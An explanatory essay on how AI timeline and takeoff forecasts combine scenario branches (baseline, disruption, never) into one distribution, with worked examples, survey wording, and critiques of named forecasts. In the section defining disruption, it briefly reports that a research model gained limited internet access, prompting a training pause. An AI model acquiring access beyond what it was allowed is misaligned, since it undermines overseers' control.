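# Mixture-of-scenarios probability distributions in AI timeline and takeoff forecasts

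## Forecast distributions and what it means to mix scenarios

A mixture-of-scenarios forecast combines several separate futures, or branches, into one probability distribution over the date of an artificial intelligence (AI) milestone. In a baseline branch, AI development continues without a major interruption; in a disruption branch, an outside event such as a war or a depression delays the milestone by years; and in a never branch, the milestone does not arrive. Each branch has its own distribution of possible dates and its own probability, or weight, and the weights sum to one. The mixture is the sum of the branches' distributions, each multiplied by its weight.

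Governments, funders and researchers plan around AI forecasts, but they often see only a single year taken from a probability distribution. They can't judge that year without knowing the distribution's shape and the scenarios it combines.

### Timelines and takeoff

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a defined milestone, and a takeoff forecast is one over the time between two milestones. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from an organisation that measures AI capabilities, makes the same distinction. Timelines run up to the Automated Coder or to a superhuman AI researcher, and takeoff runs from that researcher to superintelligence. The Automated Coder is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. A superhuman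 AI researcher could replace the company's human research staff as well, and a superintelligence would be much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, contains both timeline and takeoff forecasts. In his December 2025 timeline forecast, Eli Lifland, a member of the group, gave the Automated Coder a 10 percent chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50 percent by mid-2032 and 90 percent by 2085. In his takeoff forecast, he gave a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder in less than one year, and a 60 percent chance that it would follow in less than three. His dates have since changed considerably. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) judged in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher will likely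 arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

A forecast means little unless the forecaster specifies the milestone. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave medians 69 years apart for two milestones that sound similar: 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for machines that could fully automate every human occupation.

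### Reading the two curves

Some forecasters draw their distributions by judgement, and others simulate them. METR's model, for example, has eight uncertain inputs, such as the rate at which software improves. Each run picks a random value for every input from a stated range and computes the resulting path of automation. The dates from many runs form the distribution. Either way, the forecaster can show the result as one of two curves.

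A density curve peaks where arrival is most concentrated and slopes away on both sides. Its height is probability per unit of time, not the probability of arrival at an exact moment, which is zero on a continuous scale. UBC MDS's *Lecture 5 Continuous Distributions* gives the example of tomorrow's temperature in Vancouver, which has no chance of being exactly 18 degrees but some chance of falling in a range around it. If a forecaster puts 6 percent on a certain half-year, the average density there is 12 percent per year. The probability of arrival in any period is the area under the curve across that period, so a low stretch lasting decades can hold more probability than a tall, narrow peak.

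A cumulative curve gives, for each date t, the probability that the milestone has arrived by then, written F(t) = P(T ≤ t), where T is the unknown arrival time. The curve never falls, and it is steeper where the density is higher. The chance of arrival between two dates is the difference between the curve's heights at those dates. If a forecast includes some chance that the milestone never arrives, the curve levels off below 100 percent.

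Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, examines the density and cumulative curves of a real forecast. The forecast, by Daniel Kokotajlo, another member of the AI Futures Project, is of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At the time of the essay, his density curve peaked in 2028. His cumulative curve had reached only 27 percent by that point, crossed 50 percent in 2030 and did not reach 90 percent until after 2050. Ord also divides the probability by US presidential term: 28 percent for the current one, 35 percent for the next, 13 percent for the one after, and 24 percent for everything later.

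### Mode, median, mean and percentile

An invented example shows how the usual summary numbers differ. Suppose ten arrival times are equally likely: 2, 3, 3, 3, 5, 5, 7, 8, 14 and 20 years from now.

| Years from now | Chance of arriving then | Chance of having arrived by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 30% | 40% |
| 5 | 20% | 60% |
| 7 | 10% | 70% |
| 8 | 10% | 80% |
| 14 | 10% | 90% |
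| 20 | 10% | 100% |

The mode is the most likely time, here 3 years, and is the highest point on a density curve. The median is the earliest time by which the cumulative chance reaches one half, here 5 years. The mean, or expected value, is the sum of the possible times, each multiplied by its probability, which here is 70 divided by 10, or 7 years. Percentiles extend the idea of the median to other cumulative chances. The 10th percentile is the time by which the cumulative chance reaches 10 percent (2 years), and the 90th is the time by which it reaches 90 percent (14 years). The range between them is an 80 percent interval.

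The late end of the distribution affects the mean more than the median or mode. Moving the last arrival from 20 years to 120 raises the mean from 7 to 17 but leaves the mode and median unchanged. If the last arrival is instead "never", there is no mean. *what do you mean by a two year agi timeline* makes this point about casual talk of timelines (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose name for AI that can do nearly everything people can). A forecaster can still compute a conditional mean of about 5.6 years over the nine cases in which the milestone arrives, but that number leaves out the tenth case. The median is still 5. All of these numbers can mislead in forecasts with several branches, and seeing why requires the full mixture.

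### What the mixture formula describes

Let the branches be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Write w_i for the weight of branch i, and F_i(t) for the chance that the milestone arrives by time t if branch i is the one that happens. The mixture is then

F(t) = w_1 F_1(t) + w_2 F_2(t) + w_3 F_3(t) + …

or, more briefly, F(t) = Σ w_i F_i(t). In words: to find the chance of arrival by a given date, take the chance in each branch, multiply it by the probability of that branch, and add. This is ordinary probability, and it holds as long as the branches do not overlap and leave nothing out. The densities add up in the same way, f(t) = Σ w_i f_i(t). For a never branch F_i(t) is zero at every date, so its weight counts towards the total of one and contributes nothing to the curve.

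The formula averages the scenarios' probabilities, not their dates. Suppose there are two equally weighted branches, again invented, and the milestone arrives in exactly 5 years in one and exactly 25 in the other. The mixture puts a half chance on year 5 and a half chance on year 25. Averaging the two dates gives year 15, when the milestone arrives in neither branch. A person who prepared for year 15 would be either ten years late or ten years early.

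To sample from a mixture, one first draws a branch, with probabilities equal to the weights, and then draws a date from that branch's distribution. Only one branch happens, so a 25 percent weight on a war means a one-in-four chance of a war and its full delay, rather than a quarter of the delay in every future. Much of a mixture's width can come from uncertainty about which branch will occur. In the two-date example, all of it does, because the date within each branch is certain.

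Forecasters reasoned this way informally well before they had detailed models. On LessWrong, a forum where many AI forecasters write, someone asked whether people should push their expectations much further out if a certain date passed without AGI, since by then AGI might have proved far harder than it looked or civilisation might have collapsed. One answer was that expectations are "bumpy", because either ordinary deep learning will produce AGI within about two decades or a major roadblock stands in the way. Such a distribution is usually called bimodal, meaning that its density has two peaks, though mixing two scenarios does not always produce two peaks.

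In 2020 another thread on the forum asked people to post their whole distributions. One participant gave 25 percent weight to reaching AGI by scaling up and combining existing techniques, with a median of 2029, and 75 percent to needing fundamental breakthroughs. He spread the second part evenly over the century and left 15 percent of his total probability for after 2100. When another reader found the sharp early peak suspicious, the participant replied that if existing methods could work at all, they would probably do so within about 13 years, and after that they would probably have hit their limits. Others on the forum have doubted that anyone knows enough to justify such a sharp drop after the peak, since projects overrun and new ideas take an uncertain time to produce results, which would make the decline more gradual.

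### Futures, models and opinions

Forecasters use the same sum for three different jobs, and a weight means something different in each.

A mixture can combine different possible futures. *Updating my AI timelines* explains a fairly late date for transformative AI, defined there as AI that could push world economic growth above 30 percent a year. The date allows for coordinated delays, unrelated catastrophes and a 15 percent chance that the whole line of reasoning is fundamentally wrong. Without these allowances, the forecaster would weakly bet on arrival before 2039. The weight on a catastrophe is the probability of an event, and people will eventually know whether it happened. The forecaster includes the 15 percent in the same estimate, but it measures doubt about the reasoning itself.

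A mixture of models can express uncertainty about which model is right. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates when the Automated Coder will arrive by extrapolating three quantities: the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, the revenue of the leading AI company, and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady pace. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's central guesses were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Each author assigned weights to the three methods, and the AI Futures Project combined the results "via a weighted mixture".

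Here a weight expresses how far an author trusts a method, not the probability of one of several competing events, and all three methods could be wrong together. Mixing them also can't add a future that all three leave out. The group's forecasts are conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, so the combined curve excludes a government-imposed pause whatever the weights. The similar dates from the three methods are some evidence about the pace of unhindered progress, but they don't show how likely a hindrance is. Using several methods is still worthwhile because one model's forecast can depend heavily on a single uncertain input. METR points out that in an earlier version of the group's model, the input that governs whether the task-length trend speeds up could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

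The third use is to combine people's opinions. Forethought's essay compares 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil of when AI could replace 99 percent of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart but their distributions overlapped a good deal, and Ord thinks it would be reasonable for a reader to adopt a mixture of the three. The weights would then express trust in forecasters. Each person's distribution may already be a mixture of futures, which would make the pooled curve a mixture of mixtures. Pooling makes sense only if everyone answered the same question, which they did not if one person assumed peace and another allowed for war.

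### An invented example

The following sections return to one invented example. The numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy and are not anyone's estimate of when a real milestone will arrive. In every branch, time is measured in years from the day of the forecast, so the 20 years in the disruption branch start on that day, not when the disruption begins.

| Branch (invented) | Weight | Arrival time, in years from now |
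|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.65 | Lognormal, median 5, log-spread 0.5 |
| Disruption | 0.25 | Lognormal, median 20, log-spread 0.4 |
| Never | 0.10 | No arrival at any date |

For simplicity, the mixture has no separate stagnation branch, in which progress slows for internal reasons such as a missing idea or the end of fast growth in computing power.

A quantity is lognormal when its logarithm follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. If a waiting time is lognormal, arrival in half the median time or less is as likely as arrival in double the median time or more. A lognormal time can never be negative, and its density rises quickly to a peak and then falls slowly. The log-spread is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the time, and it sets how wide the curve is. Dividing and multiplying the median by e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the log-spread gives a range that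 contains about 68 percent of the branch's probability. The baseline branch has a log-spread of 0.5, so the factor is about 1.65 and the range is 3.0 to 8.2 years. The disruption branch has a log-spread of 0.4, so the factor is about 1.49 and the range is 13.4 to 29.8 years. The chance of arrival by time t within either branch is Φ(ln(t/m)/s), where m is the median, s is the log-spread and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

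The lognormal is a conventional choice, but it is open to dispute. In *What’s a good probability distribution family*, a LessWrong discussion of AGI timelines, one contributor calls it a good first guess that puts too little probability in both tails, and another proposes a mixture of lognormals. The invented example is a mixture of that kind, with an added branch in which the event never happens.

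## What published forecasts assume about disruption

Few published forecasts include a table of branches and weights like the one in the invented forecast. A reader who sees a median of 2032 or 2047 has to check the wording of the question, the definition of the milestone or an appendix to work out which futures the forecaster counted. If the forecaster left out disruption, the date describes roughly the baseline branch alone. A date that includes disruption describes the whole mixture, so a reader who adds a few years for war or regulation counts the same delay twice.

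### The no-disruption clause in expert surveys

The 2047 and 2116 medians that the AI Futures Project cites come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The answers are three years old, and the first median had become 13 years earlier in the year before the survey, so both are now out of date. The questions still matter because only one of them ruled out disruption.

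That question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". On that assumption, the combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance of reaching it by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. A respondent who expected a world war in the 2030s had to set that expectation aside.

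Respondents also had to "think feasibility, not adoption". For narrower tasks in the same survey, Grace and colleagues defined feasible to mean that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. A law against replacing doctors with machines would therefore not delay feasibility, but a ban on large training runs could. It is unclear whether respondents would have treated such a ban as a "major negative disruption", and those who welcomed a pause might not have called it negative.

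The clause is at least a decade older than the 2023 survey. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, used the same words when they polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Of the 549 experts, 170 replied. The milestone was a machine that could match or beat a typical person in most professions. In 2011 Sandberg and Bostrom had asked 35 people at a conference a similar question, "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". That condition excludes fewer scenarios. A depression that cut research budgets for a decade would be a major negative disruption but not a global catastrophe that halts progress, so only the 2011 respondents should have allowed for it.

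Müller and Bostrom also let respondents give some probability to the milestone never arriving. For each of three probabilities (10, 50 and 90 percent), respondents chose a year up to 5000 or ticked "never". Two people ticked "never" for 10 percent, 7 for 50 percent and 28 for 90 percent. Those 28 meant that their probability of arrival would never reach 90 percent, so each gave more than 10 percent to no arrival, even in a world without disruption, but did not necessarily predict that outcome.

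Müller and Bostrom reported the "never" answers separately and left them out of the averages. This hardly affects the 50 percent date, but it could affect the 90 percent date, for which the median answer was 2075. If that median omits the 28 "never" answers, counting them as later than every dated answer would move it to about the 60th percentile of the 142 dated answers. The published figures therefore leave out disruption because the question excluded it, and they leave out some of the probability of "never" because of the averaging.

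An earlier poll kept "never" in its main results. At a 2006 conference, organisers asked 123 people when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Fifty chose "more than 50 years" and another fifty chose "never".

### Why the gap between 2047 and 2116 does not measure disruption

The 2116 date is for "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents were again asked to consider feasibility rather than adoption, but they were not told to assume that there would be no disruption. The 69 years between 2047 and 2116 are not necessarily the researchers' allowance for wars, depressions and bans.

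Grace and colleagues list the missing clause as a possible cause of the gap, but write that they do not know what accounts for it. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. The different wording may have led respondents to give inconsistent answers about the same event, or they may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than this argument implies. The order of questions also differed. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then thought of an occupation that would be among the last. Someone who has just thought of such an occupation may well choose a later year.

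The survey can't separate these causes, because no group answered the same question with and without the clause. It does show that the form of a question can change forecasts substantially. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents for the year by which a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. For high-level machine intelligence, the first form gave a 50 percent chance within 17 years and the second within 34, although the milestone and the no-disruption clause were the same in both.

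A rough calculation also counts against disruption as the whole explanation. If the clause made the only difference, the chance of full automation by any date would be at least the probability of no disruption multiplied by the chance of arrival by that date without disruption. The undisrupted forecast is 10 percent for 2027 and 50 percent for 2047, and a straight line between the two gives about 30 percent for 2037. The forecast for full automation is only 10 percent for 2037. The probability of no disruption could then be at most one third, so the researchers would have had to give at least two-thirds probability to a major disruption of science. They may have been pessimistic, but a missing clause is weak evidence that they were that pessimistic.

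The gap has also changed more than opinions about war and economic depression plausibly would. It was 75 years in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. If the gap measured the researchers' allowance for disruption, that allowance would have shrunk by 35 years in little more than one year. A simple, direct test would be to ask two random groups the same question and include the clause for only one of them.

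### Progress "as fast as is technically feasible"

Surveys print their assumptions next to the question, but the AI Futures Project had not settled what its forecasts assumed. In an appendix to its August 2026 update, it acknowledges that it had not made clear whether it was forecasting when milestones would actually appear, or when they would appear if nothing such as government intervention slowed AI down. Its supplementary materials implied an allowance for non-technical slowdowns, but the group had not thought much about the question, and some authors were explicitly assuming no such slowdowns. From that update on, all of its forecasts assume that progress goes "as fast as is technically feasible".

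The group's earlier dates are therefore hard to interpret. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, but readers can't tell how much either date allows for a slowdown. Lifland's December 2025 forecast also placed 10 percent of his probability after 2085, which could reflect very slow technical progress, a long pause, or some of each.

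Forecasters use "all-things-considered" for a final view after they have adjusted a model's output for whatever the model leaves out. What they adjust for varies, so the phrase alone does not establish whether a forecast accounts for disruption. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to the 2025 scenario, forecasts when the leading company will internally develop a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder. It uses two models and then adjusts for outside factors such as geopolitics. According to a commentary on the forecast, *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, one model gave Lifland a median of 2028, and his all-things-considered median was 2030.

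In the August 2026 update, Lifland explained those two extra years as caution about unknown faults in the model. His adjustments to the newer model again allow for unknown faults, and also for the possibility that a shortage of training data slows progress. His co-author, Brendan Halstead, lowered the model's 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60 percent, and its nearly 90 percent chance by January 2035 to 80 percent. His reasons included rough input data and the possibility that unreliable reasoning and poor alignment will limit how useful AI coders are. All of these corrections concern the pace of undisrupted progress, so an all-things-considered forecast can still assume that no disruption occurs.

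The AI Futures Project defends its condition by saying that such a forecast is more informative than one that tries to guess how likely various levels of slowdown are. There is a good argument for this when the reader makes policy. A government deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know what will happen if it does nothing, and a date that already assumes some chance of government action makes the answer less clear. The group also needs an unhindered case for comparison when it uses its model to estimate the effects of a policy that reduces the computing power available for AI development.

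Someone planning a pension scheme or a school curriculum needs to know when the milestone will actually arrive, so they have to add the branches the forecast leaves out. In the invented example, a forecaster who published only the baseline branch would report a 50 percent chance of arrival within five years. Adding the disruption and "never" branches lowers the chance to about 33 percent. Halstead's 60 percent chance of arrival by January 2030 needs the same adjustment. A reader who thought there was a 20 percent chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent arrival by then, and that the slowdown was equally likely at any pace of technical progress, would lower the figure to 48 percent. A reader with no opinion about slowdowns can still treat 60 percent as an upper limit if the excluded futures only delay the milestone.

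The proviso about technical pace matters because governments are more likely to step in when progress is alarmingly fast. In another invented case, technical progress alone would bring the milestone in 2028 or 2040 with equal probability, and governments would halt half of the fast futures and none of the slow ones. If a forecaster imagines every future with any halt removed, which is the natural reading of "as fast as is technically feasible", the chance of arrival by 2028 is 50 percent. If the forecaster instead discards the futures in which a halt occurs, the chance falls to one third, because 25 of every 75 remaining futures are fast.

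The mixture formula requires the one-third figure. Futures without a halt have a weight of 75 percent, and 75 percent of one third gives the true 25 percent chance of arrival by 2028. Multiplying 75 percent by the published 50 percent would give 37.5 percent, which is too high. So someone who restores a slowdown branch to a forecast of this kind should also ask whether the slowdown would mostly remove the early dates.

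The group's November 2026 update is still conditional, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Taken literally, that excludes a treaty or a moratorium but not a war that happens to destroy chip factories. The August wording excludes both kinds of disruption.

### Trends and leftover probability in the biological anchors report

A forecaster can also leave out disruption without stating any condition, by extending trends. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report that became one of the most influential AI forecasts of its time. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model, meaning one with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's, and then projected when a developer could afford that much. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* summarises her results as a more than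 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50 percent by 2055 and about 80 percent by 2100.

Cotra's forecast is a mixture of models. Her six "biological anchors" are hypotheses that use the human brain, the genome or evolution to estimate how much computation is needed to train transformative AI.

| Hypothesis about the computation needed | Weight |
|---|---|
| Neural network with brain-like processing power, short training tasks | 15% |
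| The same, medium-length tasks | 30% |
| The same, long tasks | 20% |
| Human genome | 10% |
| Evolution since the first neurons | 10% |
| One human childhood and youth | 5% |
| All six are far too low | 10% |

None of these weights is assigned to a war, a depression or a ban. Such events could affect the probabilities only through the projections of what developers can afford, which rest on cheaper computing, better algorithms and rising spending. Karnofsky explains that the rise in spending, which takes the cost of a single training run to $1 trillion and beyond, depends partly on a growing economy and on AI's growing share of it. A long depression would break that trend.

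Cotra thought that her model gave too much probability to early dates, because unforeseen bottlenecks such as regulation could cause delays. She also thought it gave too little to dates more than 50 years away, because by then researchers would probably have found other routes to transformative AI. These caveats indicate which way to adjust the curve, but not by how much.

The 10 percent in the last row is the probability that transformative AI needs far more computation than any anchor implies, which would make it late but not impossible. In the detailed results, the cumulative chance is about 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100, where her projections stop. The remaining 22 points could all represent arrival after 2100. If the last row contributes nothing before then, it accounts for 10 of those points, and the other 12 come from anchors whose requirements nobody could afford by 2100.

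The last row also has little effect on the median. Removing it and scaling up the other weights to total one raises the chance by 2050 from 47 to 52 percent and moves the median from about 2052 to just before 2050.

Even if every trend continues, Cotra's curve gives only the date when someone could pay for the computation. Karnofsky notes that the method assumes transformative AI would then probably follow, although a developer would also need researchers, experiments and a workable way to train AI on the hardest tasks.

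### The smoothness objection to AI 2027

A scenario written as a story follows a single path and doesn't assign probabilities to alternatives. In *AI 2027*, published in 2025, AI comes close to automating coding in early 2027, and companies reach superintelligence within about a year. The story has two endings, but they diverge only after AI has largely taken over AI research, so neither shows how an earlier disruption would change the timeline.

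In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms, who writes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) but not on its behalf, calls the AI 2027 scenario "unrealistically smooth". As he describes the method, *AI 2027* goes step by step, choosing the most plausible next event each time. People who plan a building project that way usually finish late, because even if each step will probably go well, at least one will probably go wrong. His list of possible shocks includes tariffs on chips, a terrorist attack, a war over Taiwan, the exposure of an important chief executive as a criminal, and sudden legislation.

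Harms argues that shocks slow progress more than they speed it up, because a hardware breakthrough can't speed it up as much as firm regulation or the collapse of civilisation can slow it down. There is also less room for a milestone to come early than late, since one that is three years away can come at most three years early but can be delayed for decades. A story without shocks will therefore tend to give a date before the median. Harms put the loss of human control at the end of 2027 in the single most likely story, but his median was around 2030 or 2031.

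Lifland made much the same point in an interview with Filan (2026), *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. If some very strange event has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, he said, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will leave it out every month and end up with too few strange events. Over the 30 months from mid-2025 to the end of 2027, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97^30, or about 60 percent. "Maybe we should have sampled more crazy things happening," Lifland said, though he added that critics would then have seized on whichever unlikely event the authors chose.

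On LessWrong, one reader of Harms's essay objected that even the most likely story should contain an obstacle, because most three-year plans meet one. Another replied that this depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. With Lifland's 3 percent, a story with no strange event has a probability of 40 percent, while one with exactly one such event, in a particular month, has a probability of about 1 percent. The smooth story is therefore far more likely than any single alternative, though less likely than all the alternatives combined. Lifland acknowledged part of this to Filan, saying that the whole *AI 2027* team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, and that Kokotajlo's median had been similar when they began writing but had moved later by the time they published.

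The size of the correction is less certain than its direction. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that disruptions to chip production would slow AI only after a lag, and Harms agreed and became less confident about his example of a crisis around Taiwan. The lag matters most for near milestones. If the Automated Coder is a year away, companies may already own most of the chips they need, so a blockade would delay later milestones more.

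Progress since publication has been slower than in the scenario, as Harms expected, but not because of a great shock. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that progress was going at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed. At 75 percent, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Part of the shortfall is a correction to the starting point, since the group now thinks AI was speeding up research less in 2025 than it had assumed. Sixteen months without a catastrophe are weak evidence about the tail, because even at a 3 percent monthly risk, the chance of such a stretch is about 61 percent.

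### What to look for in a published date

Four details usually determine which futures a forecast date covers, and they often appear in the question text or an appendix rather than near the headline number.

- Is there a disruption clause, and how severe an event does it exclude? If there is no clause, the forecaster may have allowed for disruption or may never have thought about it.
- Does the milestone have to be feasible, to exist inside a company, or to be in wide use? Regulation and slow customers can hold back use for years after the technology exists.
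- Is there a cut-off year? Probability beyond it may mean "later" or "never", and some forecasters remove it altogether, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in 2026 by asking for dates on the assumption that the milestone arrives before 2100.
- What does the forecaster assume about policy? A forecast can allow for wars and depressions and still leave out a deliberate pause, or the reverse.

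## Choosing the branches and their weights

A reader who knows which scenarios a published date leaves out can add them back as branches. No formula gives the weights, but a few rules prevent errors in dividing probability among the branches, and some published estimates provide a starting point.

### Dividing the future without gaps or overlaps

If two branches can happen together, the forecaster counts some futures twice, and if a future fits no branch, the forecast leaves it out. A list of "war", "regulation" and "steady progress" has both faults, since a war can bring emergency regulation, and progress can slow without war or regulation.

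The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys more than 300 AI experts every month, drew criticism in 2025 for a gap of this kind. It offered scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, but no "none of these" option. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, compose a three-minute song as good as a major label's, and load a dishwasher in some homes. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that this was already close to AGI, so anyone who expected much less had no accurate answer.

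One of the report's authors, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the question asked which scenario would match reality best, so the slow scenario covered anything slower and the rapid one anything faster. The author said that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, and that opinions about the starting point differed so much that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

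That defence is fair for a survey question but not for a mixture. The "best match" wording covers the missing outcomes by putting a future with no further progress in the same branch as one with household robots, and any given milestone would arrive at very different times in those two futures. A forecaster needs either a fourth branch or a very wide distribution for the slow one.

The institute had asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, so the answers weren't branch weights, although it at first reported them as probabilities. Suppose someone gives 51 percent to an unmistakable leap in AI and 49 percent to no progress at all. Nearly every panellist would choose "rapid" in the likelier case, so this person could reasonably answer 100 percent for that scenario while believing it only 51 percent likely. The institute corrected its wording and now reports that the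 average expert expects 23 percent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario and 28 percent the slow one.

A forecaster can avoid gaps and overlaps by sorting futures with yes-or-no questions in a fixed order:

1. Does the milestone fail to arrive by the cut-off date, if there is one, or at all? Such a future belongs to the never branch.
2. Does an outside event delay the milestone by at least two years? That is a disruption.
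3. Does progress slow for internal reasons before the milestone arrives? That is stagnation.
4. Everything else is the baseline.

Each future goes to the first branch whose question gets a yes. If a war causes a depression, and AI companies then run out of ideas, the future counts only as a disruption. The forecaster can estimate the weights in the same order. In the invented example, which skips the third question, the never branch gets 10 percent. A forecaster who expects a long outside delay in about 28 percent of the remaining cases gives the disruption branch 25 percent, which leaves 65 percent for the baseline. Doubt about the forecasting method belongs with the pooling of models, not in this list, because it is not a future.

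### Defining disruption by the length of the delay

The second question includes a length of time because an event's name is a poor guide to its effect. OpenAI paused work twice in the second half of 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). From September 20 to October 1 it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

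A branch defined as "a leading company pauses" would already have happened. The two pauses together lasted about 25 days, which is far short of a two-year threshold and a little over 1 percent of the five-year median in the invented baseline, and OpenAI's competitors did not have to stop. Delays this short fall within the baseline's ordinary spread of dates.

A definition based on delay is hard to apply because nobody can observe when the event would have happened without the delay. It helps to add a visible sign, such as no growth in the world's largest training run for 18 months. The threshold for the delay should also suit the forecast, since two years matters more when the median is 2028 than when it is 2060.

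### The argument that AGI comes soon or much later

A stagnation branch needs a reason for progress to slow without an outside shock, and Todd (2025) gives one in *The case for AGI by 2030*. AI improves because companies use more computing power and employ more researchers each year, and he argues that neither can keep growing at present rates much past 2030. If companies have not built AGI (roughly, AI that matches people at most knowledge work) by around then, he thinks progress will probably slow significantly. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, the current version of the article on the 80,000 Hours site, still makes this claim.

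Todd's figures show why the growth has to end. Each year, the compute used to train leading models has more than quadrupled, and better algorithms have made the same compute about three times as effective. Together, these increase "effective" compute twelvefold a year, or about 250,000-fold over the five years from GPT-4 in 2023 to 2028, close to Todd's own figure of 300,000. He cites a projection by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a model of that size would cost about $10 billion to train, which several technology companies could afford.

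AI companies could not pay for many more years of quadrupling training compute every year. The price of a given amount of compute fell by about 30 percent a year over the past decade, according to the podcast host Rob Wiblin in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. At that rate, a company must multiply its spending by about 2.8 each year to quadruple its compute. If a single training run costs $10 billion in 2028, one in 2033 would cost about $1.7 trillion.

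Wiblin also points to a physical limit on compute growth. The world's supply of AI compute is tripling each year, but the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only 20 percent a year. Part of the difference comes from better chips, and part from diverting production away from phones, games and ordinary computers. He expects AI to take such a large share of chips and memory by 2030 that companies will have much less left to divert.

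If Todd is right, the chance of reaching AGI in any one year is fairly high until about 2030 and then drops. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance is 15 percent in each year from 2027 to 2030 and 3 percent in each later year, provided AGI has not yet arrived. The probability of arrival is then 48 percent by the end of 2030 and 14 percent in the following decade, which leaves 38 percent for after 2040.

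The weight of this kind of stagnation branch is the probability that growth runs out before the milestone arrives, so a forecaster can't choose it independently of the baseline. In the invented example, half of the baseline branch's probability falls after year 5. If growth were certain to run out at year 5, that half, or 32.5 percent of the total probability, would move to a stagnation branch with later dates.

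### Objections and evidence from 2026

Todd allows for intermediate cases as well as AGI arriving "much later," and a rough calculation suggests that a compute limit alone would not delay it for generations. Suppose AI companies can divert no more chips, the number of chip-printing machines keeps growing by 20 percent a year, and the best chips keep improving by 35 percent a year, the historical rate Todd gives. Compute would then grow by a factor of about 1.6 a year. A tenfold increase would take 4.8 years, compared with 1.7 years at the present rate of fourfold a year. If progress depended only on compute, a milestone two years away would move to about six years away. A delay of several decades would need another cause, such as a missing idea.

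AI may also relieve the shortage of researchers. Anthropic reports that its model Claude now writes 80 percent of the company's code. Wiblin points out that coding is only one part of research, and that experiments need compute however many researchers there are. If compute is the bottleneck, a company that replaced all its staff with AI might only double its pace of research, though he thinks a tenfold or twentyfold increase is also possible. The limit on staff therefore looks weaker than the limit on compute.

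AI companies have had more money than sceptics expected. In 2025 one of Todd's critics noted that Anthropic itself projected revenue of only $34.5 billion for 2027, which hardly suggested AGI by then. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $68 billion (Fortune, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). But its growth fell from about 144 percent in one quarter to 47 percent in the next. OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed near $50 billion in October and November, according to another Fortune report.

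In July, Wiblin thought the two companies were on course for combined annualized revenue of more than $200 billion by the end of the year, and the latest figures add up to about $118 billion. He estimates that the industry is investing about $600 billion in AI in 2026 and needs roughly that much revenue each year to earn a good return. Investors may therefore cut back before the supply of chips runs short. The evidence supports Todd's view that growth at this pace is temporary, but it doesn't show that this growth will end in 2030.

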